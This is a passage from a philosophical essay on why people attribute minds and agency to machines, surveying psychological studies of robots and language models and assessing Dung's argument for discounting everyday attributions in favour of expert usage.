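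A profile can show differences that a yes-or-no answer leaves out. For example, a bacterium maintains itself but doesn't reason, while a language model with tools may plan at length but doesn't maintain itself. A profile also makes it less tempting to infer from a high planning score that a system must have interests of its own.

Measuring agency on several scales doesn't explain it unless something connects the scales. Dias Ferreira criticises people who treat agency as the sum of a model, a memory, tools, goals and a feedback loop, since a system could have all of these and still fail to organise what it does around an aim. Likewise, if a system scored well on each scale because of a different, unconnected part, it isn't clear that there would be one agent at all. Someone also has to decide whether a system with middling scores on every scale is more of an agent than one that scores very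 high on a single scale.

The method also needs a way of choosing which usages to admit. Acting on behalf of a principal could be a scale, and so could the chemist's power to bleach, but neither belongs in an account of how a cat differs from a flower. A usage should count if the people who use it were trying to draw that kind of contrast. This excludes the common law and gives little weight to the textbook usage that covers thermostats. It includes the everyday speaker who asks whether the boy fell or pushed, and the biologist who thinks a bacterium does something that a stone can't. DiFrisco and Gawne's complaint is then a reason to examine the biologist's claim more closely before giving it its own scale.

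## What leads people to attribute minds to machines

People say that the satnav wants them to turn left, or that the printer has decided not to work. These are folk attributions, in which ordinary people ascribe mental states or agency to something. A definition of agency should respect the usage of everyday speakers, among others, so it matters what prompts such remarks and whether the speakers mean them. Psychologists have good evidence on the first question but much less on the second.

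### Moving shapes and perceived minds

In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short silent film in which two triangles and a circle move in and around a rectangle with a flap for a door, and asked them to write down what happened. Only one student described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms. The others wrote about living beings, usually people, who chased, fought and hid from each other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) notes that later experiments extended the finding, and that simple patterns of motion can make things seem alive and goal-directed. Presumably none of the students believed that a triangle was frightened, so the experiment shows how easily people describe things in mental terms, but not what they believe about those things.

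Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner (2007) studied which mental capacities people think go together. In an online survey, roughly 2,000 people compared pairs of characters, judging, for example, which was more able to feel pain. The survey covered 18 capacities and 13 characters, including a baby, a dog, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. The researchers used factor analysis, a method that combines ratings that rise and fall together into a single score. Two scores captured nearly all the variation. They called the first experience, which included hunger, fear, pain and consciousness, and the second agency, which included self-control, planning, memory and communication. People gave Kismet a middling score for agency and almost none for experience.

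"Agency" in this sense is a set of abilities, which isn't the same as being able to act. Someone might give a robot a high score because it remembers and communicates well, without thinking it ever does anything in the sense in which the patient kicked the ball.

Adam Arico, Brian Fiala, Robert Goldberg and Shaun Nichols (2011) proposed that people automatically classify a thing as an agent if it has eyes, moves in a distinctive way or interacts with its surroundings. This classification, they argued, disposes people to attribute conscious states to the thing, such as pain or anger, even if they reject the idea on reflection. To test this, the researchers asked people to judge as fast as they could whether various mental properties applied to insects, plants, artifacts and other things. People attributed conscious states only to things that typically display the cues for agency, and they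 took longer to deny such states to those things than to others.

The delay fits the theory, since overruling a first impression takes time. But people are also slower to answer hard questions, and whether an insect feels pain is a harder question than whether a plant does. The experiment measured judgments about conscious states, and it is an inference from the theory that people reach those judgments by first classifying the thing as an agent.

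### Three works on robots

Dung cites three works on folk attributions to robots. The broadest is Thellman, de Graaf and Ziemke's *Mental State Attribution to Robots* (2022), a systematic review of 155 empirical studies. It found that people's tendency to attribute mental states depends on their age and motivation as well as on the robot's behaviour, appearance and identity. People attribute mental states more readily to robots than to computers, and more readily still to humans, though socially interactive behaviour seems to alter this pattern. The review also found that results conflict depending on the source of evidence, as what people report about robots doesn't always match what their own behaviour or brain activity suggests.

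A study by Sari Nijssen and colleagues (2019) is only partly about agency because it measures moral concern. In its moral dilemmas, people could sacrifice one human, humanoid robot or obviously mechanical robot to save a group of injured humans. In some versions, a story beforehand described the robot as having its own thoughts and feelings. The more human the description made the robot seem, the less willing people were to sacrifice it. Because the researchers supplied the robot's mind in the story, the result shows more about how people respond to such a description than about what they would have thought of the robot without it.

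Dennis Küster, Aleksandra Swiderska and David Gunkel (2021) studied how online videos of robots shape viewers' perceptions of mind and morality and their fears about robots. Videos are an important source of people's beliefs about robot minds because many people have never met a humanoid robot, but the videos' makers choose what the robot appears to do.

### Appearance

The clearest way to study the effect of appearance is to change only a robot's appearance. Elizabeth Broadbent and colleagues (2013) had people use a blood-pressure monitor with help from a robot whose screen showed a humanlike face, a silver face or no face. People perceived the most mind in the robot when it had the humanlike face.

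Manzi, Peretti and colleagues (2020), in *A Robot Is Not Worth Another*, asked children aged five, seven and nine about the mental states of two humanoid robots, NAO and the more mechanical-looking Robovie. The five-year-olds tended to attribute more mental states to robots than the older children did, whichever robot they saw. The older children attributed more to NAO than to Robovie. Appearance thus seems to matter more as children grow up, but the two robots differ in so many ways that the comparison can't show which feature made the difference.

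### Motion and responsiveness

Serena Marchesi and colleagues (2019) developed a questionnaire that offers people two descriptions of the same behaviour, one mechanical and one mental. Participants look at a series of pictures of iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot, and move a slider towards the description they find more plausible. One pair is "iCub classifies cubes by color" and "iCub would like to keep this cube". On average people leaned somewhat towards the mechanical descriptions, but they chose the mental ones in nearly half the cases.

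The same research group later used this method to study the effect of meeting the robot. The American Psychological Association's *Human-like robots may be perceived as having mental states* describes three experiments with 119 participants in total. In two of them, iCub greeted people, made eye contact and responded to short films with sounds and expressions of sadness, awe or happiness. In the third, it avoided eye contact and beeped. People became more likely to choose mental descriptions of the robot's behaviour after watching the films with the sociable version, but not after watching with the beeping one. The sociable version combined eye contact, conversation and emotional display, so the experiments don't show which of these mattered. But appearance alone can't explain the result, because the robot's body was the same throughout.

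### Language

In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that picked out keywords in what people typed and turned their statements back into questions. Some users responded as though it understood them, a tendency researchers still call the ELIZA effect. Technical knowledge doesn't always prevent it. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* (2026) describes the Google engineer who claimed in 2022 that the company's conversational system LaMDA was sentient, because it seemed able to discuss emotions and self-awareness.

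More recent research varies what the system writes. *AI models as consciousness attributors* (2026) describes a survey in which people judged dialogue from language models. Expressing emotion and commenting on its own thinking did more to make a model seem conscious than appearing knowledgeable did. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* gives "I might be wrong" as an example of such a comment, and adds references to the system's own past as another cue. The same cue could raise one respondent's rating and lower another's. For example, some readers may take an admission of doubt as a sign of inner life, while others may see it as programmed politeness.

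All of this concerns consciousness, and the same phrases may not make a system seem more like an agent. Someone could easily think a program is pursuing a goal because it books flights and corrects its own errors, even if it never mentions its feelings.

### Information about the system

What people are told about a machine also affects how much of a mind they attribute to it. Xijing Wang and Eva Krumhuber (2018) described robots as having either an economic job, such as guiding customers round a shop, or a social one, such as keeping lonely people company. Participants were more willing to ascribe emotions to the robots with social jobs. Adrian Ward and colleagues (2013) found that people who read about somebody deliberately harming a robot perceived more mind in it than people who read about the same robot without the harm.

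The best evidence about language models comes from Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*. In November 2024 they randomly assigned 470 American adults without special knowledge of AI to watch one of three videos or none. The videos were under five minutes long and shared most of their content, but each used a different one of Dennett's three ways of explaining a system. One explained the mechanisms by which language models generate text, one presented the models as tools for various tasks, and one presented them as companions with intentions. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how far language models had each of 40 mental capacities, which factor analysis sorted into three groups.

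| Kind of capacity | Average rating after the companion video | Average rating in the other three conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video raised the cognitive and emotional ratings by about half a point each. The effect remained when the researchers left out the five capacities that the video had mentioned, so people seem to have drawn further conclusions, though some may also have repeated what the video told them. The machine video, which briefly explained how language models work, and the tool video made no clear difference to these ratings compared with watching no video.

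In August 2025 Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and ten of the capacities, and found the same effect of the companion video. Participants also answered factual questions with the help of a fictitious language model called Theta. Among those who had seen the companion video, people who had not yet worked with Theta gave an average cognitive rating of 5.83, and people who had worked with it gave 5.41. Half of Theta's answers contradicted themselves, so the lower rating may reflect disappointment with a poor system more than familiarity with language models in general.

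### How strong the evidence is for each cue

Motion and responsiveness are the best-supported triggers for talk of goals and intentions. The evidence includes studies of Heider and Simmel's faceless, silent moving shapes and of robots that make eye contact. Thellman and colleagues' review also points to social interaction as a trigger. Appearance clearly matters too, but because a humanlike body often comes with humanlike movement, experiments that separate the two are more informative than comparisons between robots.

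Chen and colleagues provide randomised evidence, with a replication, on the effect of information, though the effect was modest and they measured it immediately after a single video. The evidence about language is the hardest to apply to agency, because researchers have mostly asked which phrases make a system seem conscious, and their respondents disagreed about whether some phrases make it seem more or less so.

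Whether people attribute minds to machines depends on the person as well as the machine. Freire and colleagues describe a study by Nicolas Spatola and colleagues in which participants judged mental, human and spiritual interpretations of encounters between people and robots. Among East Asian participants, those with stronger animistic beliefs, such as the belief that objects can have spirits, attributed more thought to robots but not more emotion. Among Western participants, the pattern was reversed.

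### What surveys of language models have found

For a study published in 2024, Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 US residents in July 2023 to rate ChatGPT's capacity for conscious experience from 1 (clearly none) to 100 (clearly some). Two-thirds chose a rating above 1. People who used such systems more often tended to give higher ratings.

The University of Waterloo's *Is AI conscious* (2024) announced the result under a misleading headline saying that most people answer yes. The average rating was about 26 out of 100, and anyone who chose 2 counted among the two-thirds. Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* also reported the researchers' caution that non-experts don't understand phenomenal consciousness as a psychologist or neuroscientist would.

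Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, put the same question to 410 Americans in July and August 2024. This time 43% chose the lowest rating, and the average was 21.5. Half of the ratings were 6 or below, which makes it even harder to describe the majority as believers. The lower average may reflect a different sample. Chen and colleagues found a similar decline in cognitive ratings between their two studies, from 5.58 to 5.22 on the capacities measured in both, but they also changed how they screened participants. The newest of these figures dates from August 2025, and language models have changed a lot since then.

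Colombatto and colleagues also asked about 20 other mental states. Those related to intelligence, such as planning, reasoning and deciding, averaged 59 out of 100, while those related to experience, such as fear and happiness, averaged 12. The gap resembles the one Gray, Gray and Wegner found for Kismet. It means that a survey about consciousness is a poor guide to whether people regard a language model as an agent.

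But a high rating for intelligence isn't a good guide either. In Chen and colleagues' analysis, "having intentions", "holding beliefs" and "having free will" belonged with the emotional capacities. The five items from this group that appeared in both studies averaged only about 2.2 out of 7, while five cognitive items, including reasoning and remembering, averaged over 5. These group averages don't give a separate figure for intentions, but people seem much readier to say that a language model decides than that it intends. Researchers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether ordinary people regard language models as agents, depending on whether they ask about deciding or intending.

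Frequent users gave higher consciousness ratings in 2023, but in the later survey, higher ratings went with more frequent use of "social AI" such as Replika, which offers companionship, and not with use of chatbots in general. A single survey can't show whether using a companion program persuades people that such systems are conscious or whether people who already think so are more likely to want one. There is some evidence that exposure has an effect. In an earlier experiment, which Colombatto and colleagues cite, people attributed more mental capacities to ChatGPT after reading as few as three of its answers.

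### Belief, shorthand and pretence

A woman who says that her robot vacuum cleaner wants to get back to its charger may believe that it has a desire. She may instead be using "wants" as shorthand for "has a low battery and is running its return routine". Or she may be pretending, as she would if she told her child that the vacuum cleaner was hungry. She could use the same words in all three cases, but only the first is a sincere attribution. The others are as-if attributions, in which a person talks as though a thing had a mental state without believing that it does.

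People can also respond to a machine socially out of habit. In experiments by Clifford Nass and colleagues in the 1990s, students worked with a computer and then rated its performance. They gave higher ratings when they entered them on that same computer than when they used a different one, much as people soften criticism when they give it to someone's face. Yet the students denied that they would ever be polite to a computer.

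Datteri (2025) points out that many studies record people attributing mental states to robots, but few test whether people think those states exist. He suggests that Dennett's influence may be one reason. On a common reading of Dennett, someone can take the intentional stance towards a robot without supposing that it really has beliefs or desires. A researcher who wants to know only whether people take the stance may see no need to ask whether they think the robot's mental states are real.

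The response scales add to the difficulty. Somebody who rates ChatGPT's consciousness at 25 out of 100 may mean that it is slightly conscious, that there is a one in four chance that it is conscious, or that she has no idea and doesn't want to commit. The iCub slider has a similar problem, because participants choose the more plausible of two descriptions, and someone can find "iCub would like to keep this cube" the better caption for a picture without believing it. Researchers haven't settled on a better instrument. Galvez and Hanono (2024) reviewed 501 papers for valid and reliable questionnaires about humanoid robots' mental states and included only 11. They found that the questionnaires usually treated mental state attribution as part of something else.

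### How researchers try to tell them apart

The most direct method is to offer people the distinction and let them choose. Thellman, Bergsten and colleagues (2026) did this in *Realist, Anti-realist, or Agnostic*, a pilot study with 66 people in Sweden. Participants could answer that robots have thoughts and intentions, that robots lack genuine ones, or that they didn't know. The questions used "thoughts and intentions" rather than "mind", which could also suggest feelings, so the study bears more directly on agency than the consciousness surveys do.

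| Response | Today's robots | Robots in principle |
|---|---|---|
| They have, or can have, thoughts and intentions | 3 (5%) | 12 (18%) |
| Don't know | 16 (24%) | 20 (30%) |
| They lack, or cannot have, thoughts and intentions | 47 (71%) | 34 (52%) |

Most people who denied that today's robots have thoughts explained that robots run on programs or lack a biological basis or consciousness, and several added that robots might simulate thinking. The few who said that robots do have thoughts stressed that the answer depends on how one defines thinking. The study used a small convenience sample, so the percentages may not hold for Swedes in general. But if most people deny that robots have thoughts when asked directly, and still use mental words for robots in other studies, at least some of those words are probably not sincere attributions.

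In their pilot, Thellman and colleagues also tried to separate belief from what philosophers call acceptance. To accept a claim is to adopt it voluntarily for some purpose, as a lawyer may accept her client's story to defend him. The researchers expected acceptances to change more easily than beliefs when people reason about them. So they had participants consider 15 statements, such as "Thinking is a biological process", and then asked them again about robots in principle. Of the 66 participants, 60 gave the same answer as before.

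The researchers took this as a tentative sign that the answers expressed beliefs, but granted that their prompts were brief and generic. I think the evidence is weaker than that, because the statements gave participants no new information about robots. Participants therefore had little reason to change their minds, whether they believed their first answer or merely accepted it.

Researchers can also look at what people do. Colombatto and colleagues asked participants which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, then showed them an answer that supposedly came from ChatGPT. The answer actually came from an earlier participant, which let the researchers control its quality. When the advice contradicted their own answer, people switched 58% of the time. Those who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent switched more often. Those who rated it as more conscious said they trusted it more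 in general, with a correlation of 0.25, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. But they were no more likely to take its advice, with a slightly negative correlation of −0.10.

So people who attribute intelligence to ChatGPT do at least behave differently. That doesn't show they believe it reasons or decides, since someone who regards it as a reliable reference book would also take its advice. Attributions of consciousness might matter more in a different task, such as deciding whether to insult or delete it.

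Chen and colleagues found a similar gap between ratings and behaviour. The companion video raised people's ratings of language models but did not make them noticeably more likely to agree with Theta's answers. The machine video didn't change the ratings, but people who had seen it agreed with Theta only 57% of the time when Theta contradicted itself, compared with 62% for participants overall.

Bodily reactions are harder to fake than ratings, but also harder to interpret. Astrid Rosenthal-von der Pütten and colleagues (2013) showed people videos of someone treating a toy dinosaur robot either kindly or violently, and measured the electrical conductance of their skin, which rises with arousal. The violent video aroused them more. But people also flinch when an actor falls downstairs in a film, even though they don't believe he is hurt. Francesco Bossi and colleagues (2020) recorded people's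 resting brain activity before they saw the robot iCub, and found patterns that predicted whether they would tend to describe it in mental or mechanical terms. This suggests that the tendency depends partly on the person, but it can't show whether someone who says iCub would like to keep the cube believes that it has a desire.

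## When everyday attributions to machines should be set aside

Dung asks definitions of agency to respect everyday talk, but he makes an exception for what people say about machines. Research on when people ascribe agency to AI systems doesn't count for much in his account, and where folk and expert usage conflict, he tends to follow the experts. Dung gives his reasons in two sentences. Spelled out, the argument is:

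1. Superficial features, such as physical appearance, strongly influence which mental states people attribute to AI systems.
2. Those features have no bearing on whether something is an agent.
3. Judgments that depend strongly on features with no bearing on a question are poor evidence about it.
4. Philosophers' and scientists' judgments depend less on such features.
5. So where everyday and expert usage conflict, expert usage takes precedence.

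Dung doesn't state the third and fourth steps, but the conclusion doesn't follow without them.

Suppose a history teacher gives higher marks to essays in neat handwriting. Her marks are less reliable than they look, and a colleague who marks typed copies deserves more trust. Her marks are still some evidence of an essay's quality, because she also reads the essays. Her bias toward neat handwriting is no reason to distrust her judgment of pupils' spoken answers.

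Dung's argument is likewise limited to people's attributions to AI systems. It doesn't apply to their judgments that the patient kicked the ball or that the cat is stalking the bird. Dung's conclusion refers to "folk usage of the term" without restriction, but studies of robots can't show that experts are better than everyone else at judging people and cats.

### Relevant cues

People also notice things that do matter to agency. György Gergely and colleagues (1995) showed one-year-olds an animation in which a small circle jumped over a barrier to reach a large one. Once the barrier was gone, the infants looked longer when the small circle still jumped than when it went straight across. Psychologists treat longer looking as a sign of surprise, so the infants apparently expected the circle to take the most direct route to its goal, although it had no face.

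Adults pay attention to a machine's abilities too. Markus Kneer and Michael Stuart (2021) asked people about an AI system that risked poisoning someone with a new fertiliser, and varied how capable the system was. Participants were more willing to say the system knew about the risk if they thought it had greater cognitive abilities.

Dung can accept all this, since he claims only that superficial features have a significant influence. He can add that the mixture is itself a problem. When a hotel guest says that the robot at the desk wants to help her, we can't tell from her remark whether she is responding to its smile or to the three ways it tried to find her booking. But this is a reason to find out what prompted the remark and discount it only as far as the smile was responsible, not to ignore every such remark.

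### Whether "superficial" presupposes a theory

We seem to need a theory of agency before we can say that a feature has no bearing on agency. But if a theorist uses her theory to decide which everyday judgments to discard, the remaining judgments will agree with it, and their agreement won't support it. A biologist who thinks agents need a metabolism will say that a robot that returns to its charger whenever its battery runs low only superficially resembles a hungry animal. Someone who thinks agents need only goals will say that the robot does resemble the animal and that its lack of a metabolism is superficial. Each could use Dung's argument to dismiss the judgments the other relies on.

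The best reply is that some features are irrelevant on nearly every theory. Biologists, followers of Davidson and AI engineers disagree about whether metabolism matters, but none of them thinks a plastic smile helps make something an agent. Ordinary speakers would presumably agree. If a technician removed the robot's face for cleaning, the guest might stop feeling that it wanted to help her, but she would hardly claim that its desire had been in the face. Her own standards are enough to show that something went wrong in her attribution, without anyone imposing a theory on her.

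This reply works for faces, voices and names, but not for features whose relevance is disputed, such as having a body that senses and moves. "Physical appearance" can include both kinds of feature. A humanlike hand may be only decoration, or the robot may use it to pick things up. Anyone who discounts a judgment because the hand prompted it has to know whether the robot uses the hand.

### Mental states and the concept of an agent

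The studies that Dung cites mostly measured which mental states people attribute to robots, not whether people take robots to be agents. On the standard theory, agents act on beliefs, desires and intentions, so attributing those states to a robot comes close to taking it to be an agent. Attributions of pain or consciousness are much weaker evidence about what people take an agent to be.

People can misapply a concept without having a different one. A farmer who mistakes a scarecrow for a man at dusk means the same by "man" as everyone else, but he is wrong about what is standing in the field. Likewise, if a robot's face leads people to believe it has intentions it lacks, they may be applying the ordinary concept of an agent to a machine they have misjudged.

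This makes Dung's position stronger than he suggests. A definition that excludes the robot no more departs from ordinary usage than a dictionary does when it excludes scarecrows from "man". Folk and expert usage therefore don't conflict in the way he describes, with one having to give way, and the definition doesn't need theoretical advantages to make up for departing from ordinary usage.

A real conflict over usage arises when people know the relevant facts and still disagree with the experts. Someone may know how a thermostat works and sincerely insist that it is trying to keep the room warm. Its appearance hasn't misled her, so Dung's argument is no reason to dismiss her judgment. An opponent would have to show that calling the thermostat an agent has too great a drawback, for example that it obscures the difference between acting and merely behaving.

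### Animals and infants

People also rely on eyes, faces and movement when they judge animals and infants. They decide that a cat is after a bird without examining its brain. If relying on these cues discredits what people say about robots, it seems to discredit what they say about cats as well, which would leave few familiar cases for a definition to match.

A cue that is reliable in one setting can mislead in another. The smell of strawberries is a good sign of fruit in a garden, but not in a sweet shop. In animals, eyes come with a nervous system that uses what they take in, because the two evolved together, but a company may put eyes on a robot that sees nothing because customers like them. Words can mislead in the same way. A person who says "I'd like to help" usually would. A language model has learned from human writing where such sentences belong, and could produce them there whether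 or not it wanted anything.

Researchers can also test animals in ways that don't depend on how they look. Dung mentions outcome devaluation experiments, which Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson developed in 1981. They trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then made some of the rats ill after they ate the pellets away from the lever. When those rats returned to the lever, they pressed it less. They couldn't have learned this from pressing, which no longer produced pellets. Their pressing depended on what they expected to get and how much they wanted it. The same kind of test could be used on a machine without a face.

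Some judgments about animals should be discounted. A dolphin's jaw gives it a permanent smile, and anyone who concludes from this that dolphins are always cheerful makes the same mistake as the hotel guest.

### Whether experts do better

Expert judgments about machines may be no more reliable than everyday ones. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, report that some researchers credit language models with humanlike capacities while others see only shallow pattern matching. They trace the dispute to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition. Deferring to experts therefore does not settle much about machines, just as it did not with bacteria.

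Experts may also be biased in a different direction. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) accepts that people's judgments about chatbots reflect anthropomorphising assumptions, which treat nonhuman things as human. But it argues that traditional philosophical views contain such assumptions too, which is a danger for any theory that starts from human action.

The expert usually has information that the hotel guest lacks, such as whether somebody wrote the robot's replies in advance. If the manager tells the guest, her judgment may improve at once, without any training in philosophy. So informed judgments should take precedence over uninformed ones, and experts' judgments should take precedence only when the experts are better informed about what matters.

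### Common attributions and useful ones

Dung himself relies on attributions, since he follows Dennett in ascribing goals to a system when that helps to predict its behaviour. He can consistently discount folk attributions, because how common an attribution is does not determine whether it is useful.

Dung says that the best way to predict sufficiently complex foundation models, the general-purpose models from which companies build products such as chatbots, is to treat them as aiming at accurate text prediction. Users are more likely to say that a chatbot wants to help them. The number of people who say this is evidence about the users, not the system, so we have to judge the two descriptions by how well they predict what the system does.

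Who is predicting also matters, because an attribution is evidence about a system only if it still helps someone who knows how the system works. A child at a magic show may predict the floating ball's movements quite well by supposing that it wants to stay near the magician's hand, but a stagehand who knows about the thread does better by watching the magician's fingers.

### Usefulness as evidence of agency

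List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, worries that Dennett's interpretivism makes agency depend too much on the observer. He proposes instead that a successful interpretation is evidence of agency but doesn't constitute it, much as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but isn't the ability itself. If we can explain a system well only by treating it as an agent, this is evidence that it really is one, just as the success of explanations that cite gravity is evidence that gravity exists.

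A critic might say that describing AI systems as agents is only a useful heuristic, and that they are really mechanisms. List replies that usefulness is at least good evidence that they are agents. He adds that correctly describing something as a mechanism doesn't make it incorrect to describe it as an agent. A computer is a physical system with electricity flowing through microchips, but it also runs applications, and software engineers couldn't do their work without talking about them. Similarly, people consist of cells, but they also vote and keep promises.

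Usefulness alone seems weaker evidence than List suggests. Sailors have long navigated by imagining the stars on a sphere that turns around the Earth. The method works very well, even though no such sphere exists. Astronomers can explain both where the stars appear and why imagining a sphere helps.

List could answer that the sphere and the astronomers' account are rival descriptions of the same thing, whereas a person's neurons carry out her intention to vote and don't compete with it as an explanation. To discount an attribution, then, we need a mechanism that competes with it by predicting something different. Suppose the hotel robot says "I'd love to keep you company". If it really wants company, it should try to keep the guest there when she gets up to leave, but if it is only following a script, it will play the next line whether she stays or goes.

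List's account of control offers a way to test this. A mental state is the "difference-making" cause of an action if the agent wouldn't have acted without it, and would still have acted with it in similar circumstances. His example is an intention to vote "yes", which makes him raise his arm. Experimenters could alter whatever state supposedly represents a machine's goal, leave the rest alone, and see whether its behaviour changes to suit the new goal.

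List regards the existence of such states as largely an empirical question. He cites a 2023 study in which Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that language models had learned internal representations of space and time, including individual units that encode coordinates. This is some evidence that a model can represent the world, but it doesn't show that the model has desires, which an agent in List's sense needs as well as beliefs.

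### Starting from ordinary descriptions

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, give ordinary descriptions much more authority. They start from what they call simple observations: ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, and it understands the question and tells you that the answer is Paris. They then add a series of links between mental features:

- Anything that answers questions performs speech acts, which are actions.
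- Anything that performs actions has intentions.
- Anything that has intentions has the goal of carrying them out.

Cappelen and Dever also infer knowledge from answers and belief from knowledge, and conclude that ChatGPT is a "full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent". They claim only that these inferences are reasonable and would take strong evidence to defeat, not that they hold by definition. They spend a chapter arguing that descriptions such as "ChatGPT understands questions" are neither loose talk nor pretence.

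They argue for starting there largely by comparing models with people. Human brains are opaque too, yet we learn a great deal about each other's minds without probing neurons. They also identify a fallacy in the common complaint that a language model is "just autocomplete". Even if the model is a form of autocomplete, it could also be something more, just as a hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton but still has value.

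The problem is in the first step. Guests will say that the hotel robot answered their questions about breakfast, even if it only plays a recording whenever it detects the word "breakfast". We could then use the links to infer from its answers that it has intentions. Cappelen and Dever can reply that the robot doesn't really understand or answer anything, and that learning about the recordings is the sort of evidence that defeats the original observation. That seems right, but it means that how a system works can matter to whether we observed an answer or only something that sounded like one. They say that their conclusions about ChatGPT don't depend on the details of its inner workings, but those conclusions depend at least on its not working like the robot.

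Ordinary descriptions are a reasonable place to start, and more so for a system that can handle questions nobody anticipated. But they can't settle whether a system is an agent, because people describe the robot and ChatGPT in much the same words.

### Engagement and accountability

Besides describing and predicting each other, people make agreements, object when someone breaks them, and expect an answer. The philosopher Philip Pettit has argued, largely in work on companies and other groups, that being able to take part in such dealings is a reason to treat something as an agent.

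Suppose a board of three will build a factory only if it would be both safe and profitable. Ann thinks it would be both, Bob thinks it would be profitable but unsafe, and Cara thinks it would be safe but unprofitable. The board votes two to one that the factory would be safe, two to one that it would be profitable, and two to one against building it. Nobody could deal with a board that stood by all three votes. To be a partner in an agreement, the board has to notice the inconsistency and correct it, even if this means overruling a majority of its members. Pettit thinks that a group that does this has a mind of its own, in the sense that its judgments are no longer simply those of most of its members.

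Applied to machines, Pettit's standard gives more weight to engagement than to a first impression. Cappelen and Dever observe that ChatGPT acknowledges a mistake when someone corrects it about who wrote a book. By Pettit's standard, what the system does next matters more than the apology. People can hold it to what it said if it keeps to the correction and revises whatever else depended on the mistake, but not if it repeats the mistake. People's willingness to engage with a system shows little, since they were willing to engage even with ELIZA.

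Drawing on sociology and linguistic anthropology, Timaite and Castelle argue in *Agents without Agency* (2025) that agency is a status people give to things in their dealings with them, not a property that an individual has more or less of. They tie this status to accountability, meaning whether others praise or blame the thing, grant it rights to act, or expect it to meet obligations. They compare six definitions from 1990s AI research, and only Cristiano Castelfranchi's includes any kind of accountability. They also ask whether users would give an AI agent a present and expect one in return. They think that if the question sounds absurd, people don't yet treat these systems as agents in the full sense.

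On this view, Dung's second premise is mistaken. If being an agent consists partly in how others treat you, then whatever leads people to treat a machine as an agent, including its face, affects whether it is one. Observers can also disagree about whether a machine is an agent without any of them being wrong about the machine. Timaite and Castelle say that language models are agents, but only for researchers who already ascribe to them qualities such as scheming.

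This view makes it difficult for Timaite and Castelle to state their own worry about "agency washing", in which companies escape liability by passing their products off as agents. If public attribution were enough to make a product an agent, a successful marketing campaign would make the companies' claim true. Timaite and Castelle can reply that a sales pitch isn't enough, because agency requires people to hold the system accountable consistently, or the law to do so. They can also say that agency washing is wrong because it lets companies escape blame, whether or not their claim is true.

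The more basic problem is the order of explanation. We hold the patient responsible for kicking the ball, and not for the knee jerk, because only the kick was something he did. If the kick were an action because we hold him responsible, we would have no reason to treat the two movements differently. Timaite and Castelle describe California's permits for self-driving cars, which the state has both granted and revoked, as a limited social licensing of agency. A car that loses its permit loses a status, but it can still do everything it did before. In List's comparison, Timaite and Castelle describe the driving licence, while Dung is asking about the ability to drive. The licence is worth studying, particularly for anyone who has to decide who pays when a car crashes, but studying it doesn't replace a theory of the ability.

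### Conditions for discounting

None of these views makes every attribution reliable, and none of the objections to Dung shows that discounting is always wrong. Whether to discount a particular judgment depends on evidence about that judgment. Any of the following would be a good reason:

- The judgment changes when somebody alters only the system's face, voice or name and leaves its workings alone, as happened with the face on the blood-pressure robot's screen.
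- The judgment disappears once people learn how the system works, and what they have learned predicts its behaviour better than the attribution did.
- Well-informed people who rely on the attribution do worse at predicting what the system will do in new situations than those who don't.

In the first case, we should discard only the part of the judgment that varies with the face, just as the history teacher's marks still have value to the extent that they depend on the essays.

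In the second, people changing their minds isn't enough reason to set an attribution aside. Almost any mechanism can sound deflating, and the woman who learned about her neurons began to doubt her own agency for no good reason. People who withdraw an attribution because a program is "just" calculating may be making the same mistake. Learning about a mechanism also doesn't always change people's minds. The video about mechanisms in Chen and colleagues' experiments didn't, though it may have been too short to test the attributions properly.

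We should also say which attribution has failed. In the early 1900s, crowds in Berlin watched a horse called Clever Hans tap out the answers to sums with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans did well only when he could see a questioner who knew the answer, because he was responding to tiny movements that people made without realising it. This was a good reason to stop saying that Hans could do arithmetic, but not to stop saying that he was trying to get his reward.

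### Two machines

Suppose the hotel robot has a friendly face, a warm voice and 200 recorded replies that it selects by keyword. Guests say that it likes them and wants them to enjoy their stay. These attributions should be set aside. Guests would probably make them less often if the hotel put the same equipment in a grey box. Once guests saw the keywords, they could also predict the robot's replies better from those than from its supposed wishes. For example, if a guest told it in tears that her breakfast had made her ill, it would detect the word "breakfast" and tell her when breakfast was served.

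But the robot might also have a system that keeps it upright. If somebody pushes it, it steps sideways, shifts its weight or grabs the desk, whichever works. A guest who says it is trying not to fall over is describing something an engineer would also mention. On Dung's account, this could count as minimal goal-directedness. We can discount what people say about the robot's affection for them without discounting the guest's description.

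Suppose a program orders supplies for a hospital and displays only a column of text. When a supplier runs out of gloves, the program finds another supplier. When snow closes the motorway, it sends the delivery by rail, and when somebody cancels an order by mistake, it detects the shortage and orders again. An engineer who knows how the program works can still predict much of what it does by asking what would get the gloves there on time. If she changes its goal from the fastest delivery to the cheapest, its choices change to match.

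Visitors who glance at the screen may say that the program is only a spreadsheet. If giving it a face and having it say it was worried about the gloves would have changed their answer, then their denial depends on its appearance as much as the hotel guests' praise does, and should be discounted just as much. This doesn't settle that the program is an agent. A biologist may insist that an agent needs a metabolism, and a follower of Davidson will ask whether the program has beliefs, but these doubts don't depend on how the program looks.

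Dung's argument can therefore lead us to recognise more agents as well as fewer. He attributes goals to chess programs, while most people in Thellman and colleagues' Swedish pilot denied that robots have thoughts or intentions. If they denied it because robots don't look alive, setting their judgments aside would favour Dung's more generous view. But the reasons they gave mostly had nothing to do with appearance, and someone who disagrees with those reasons has to argue against them.

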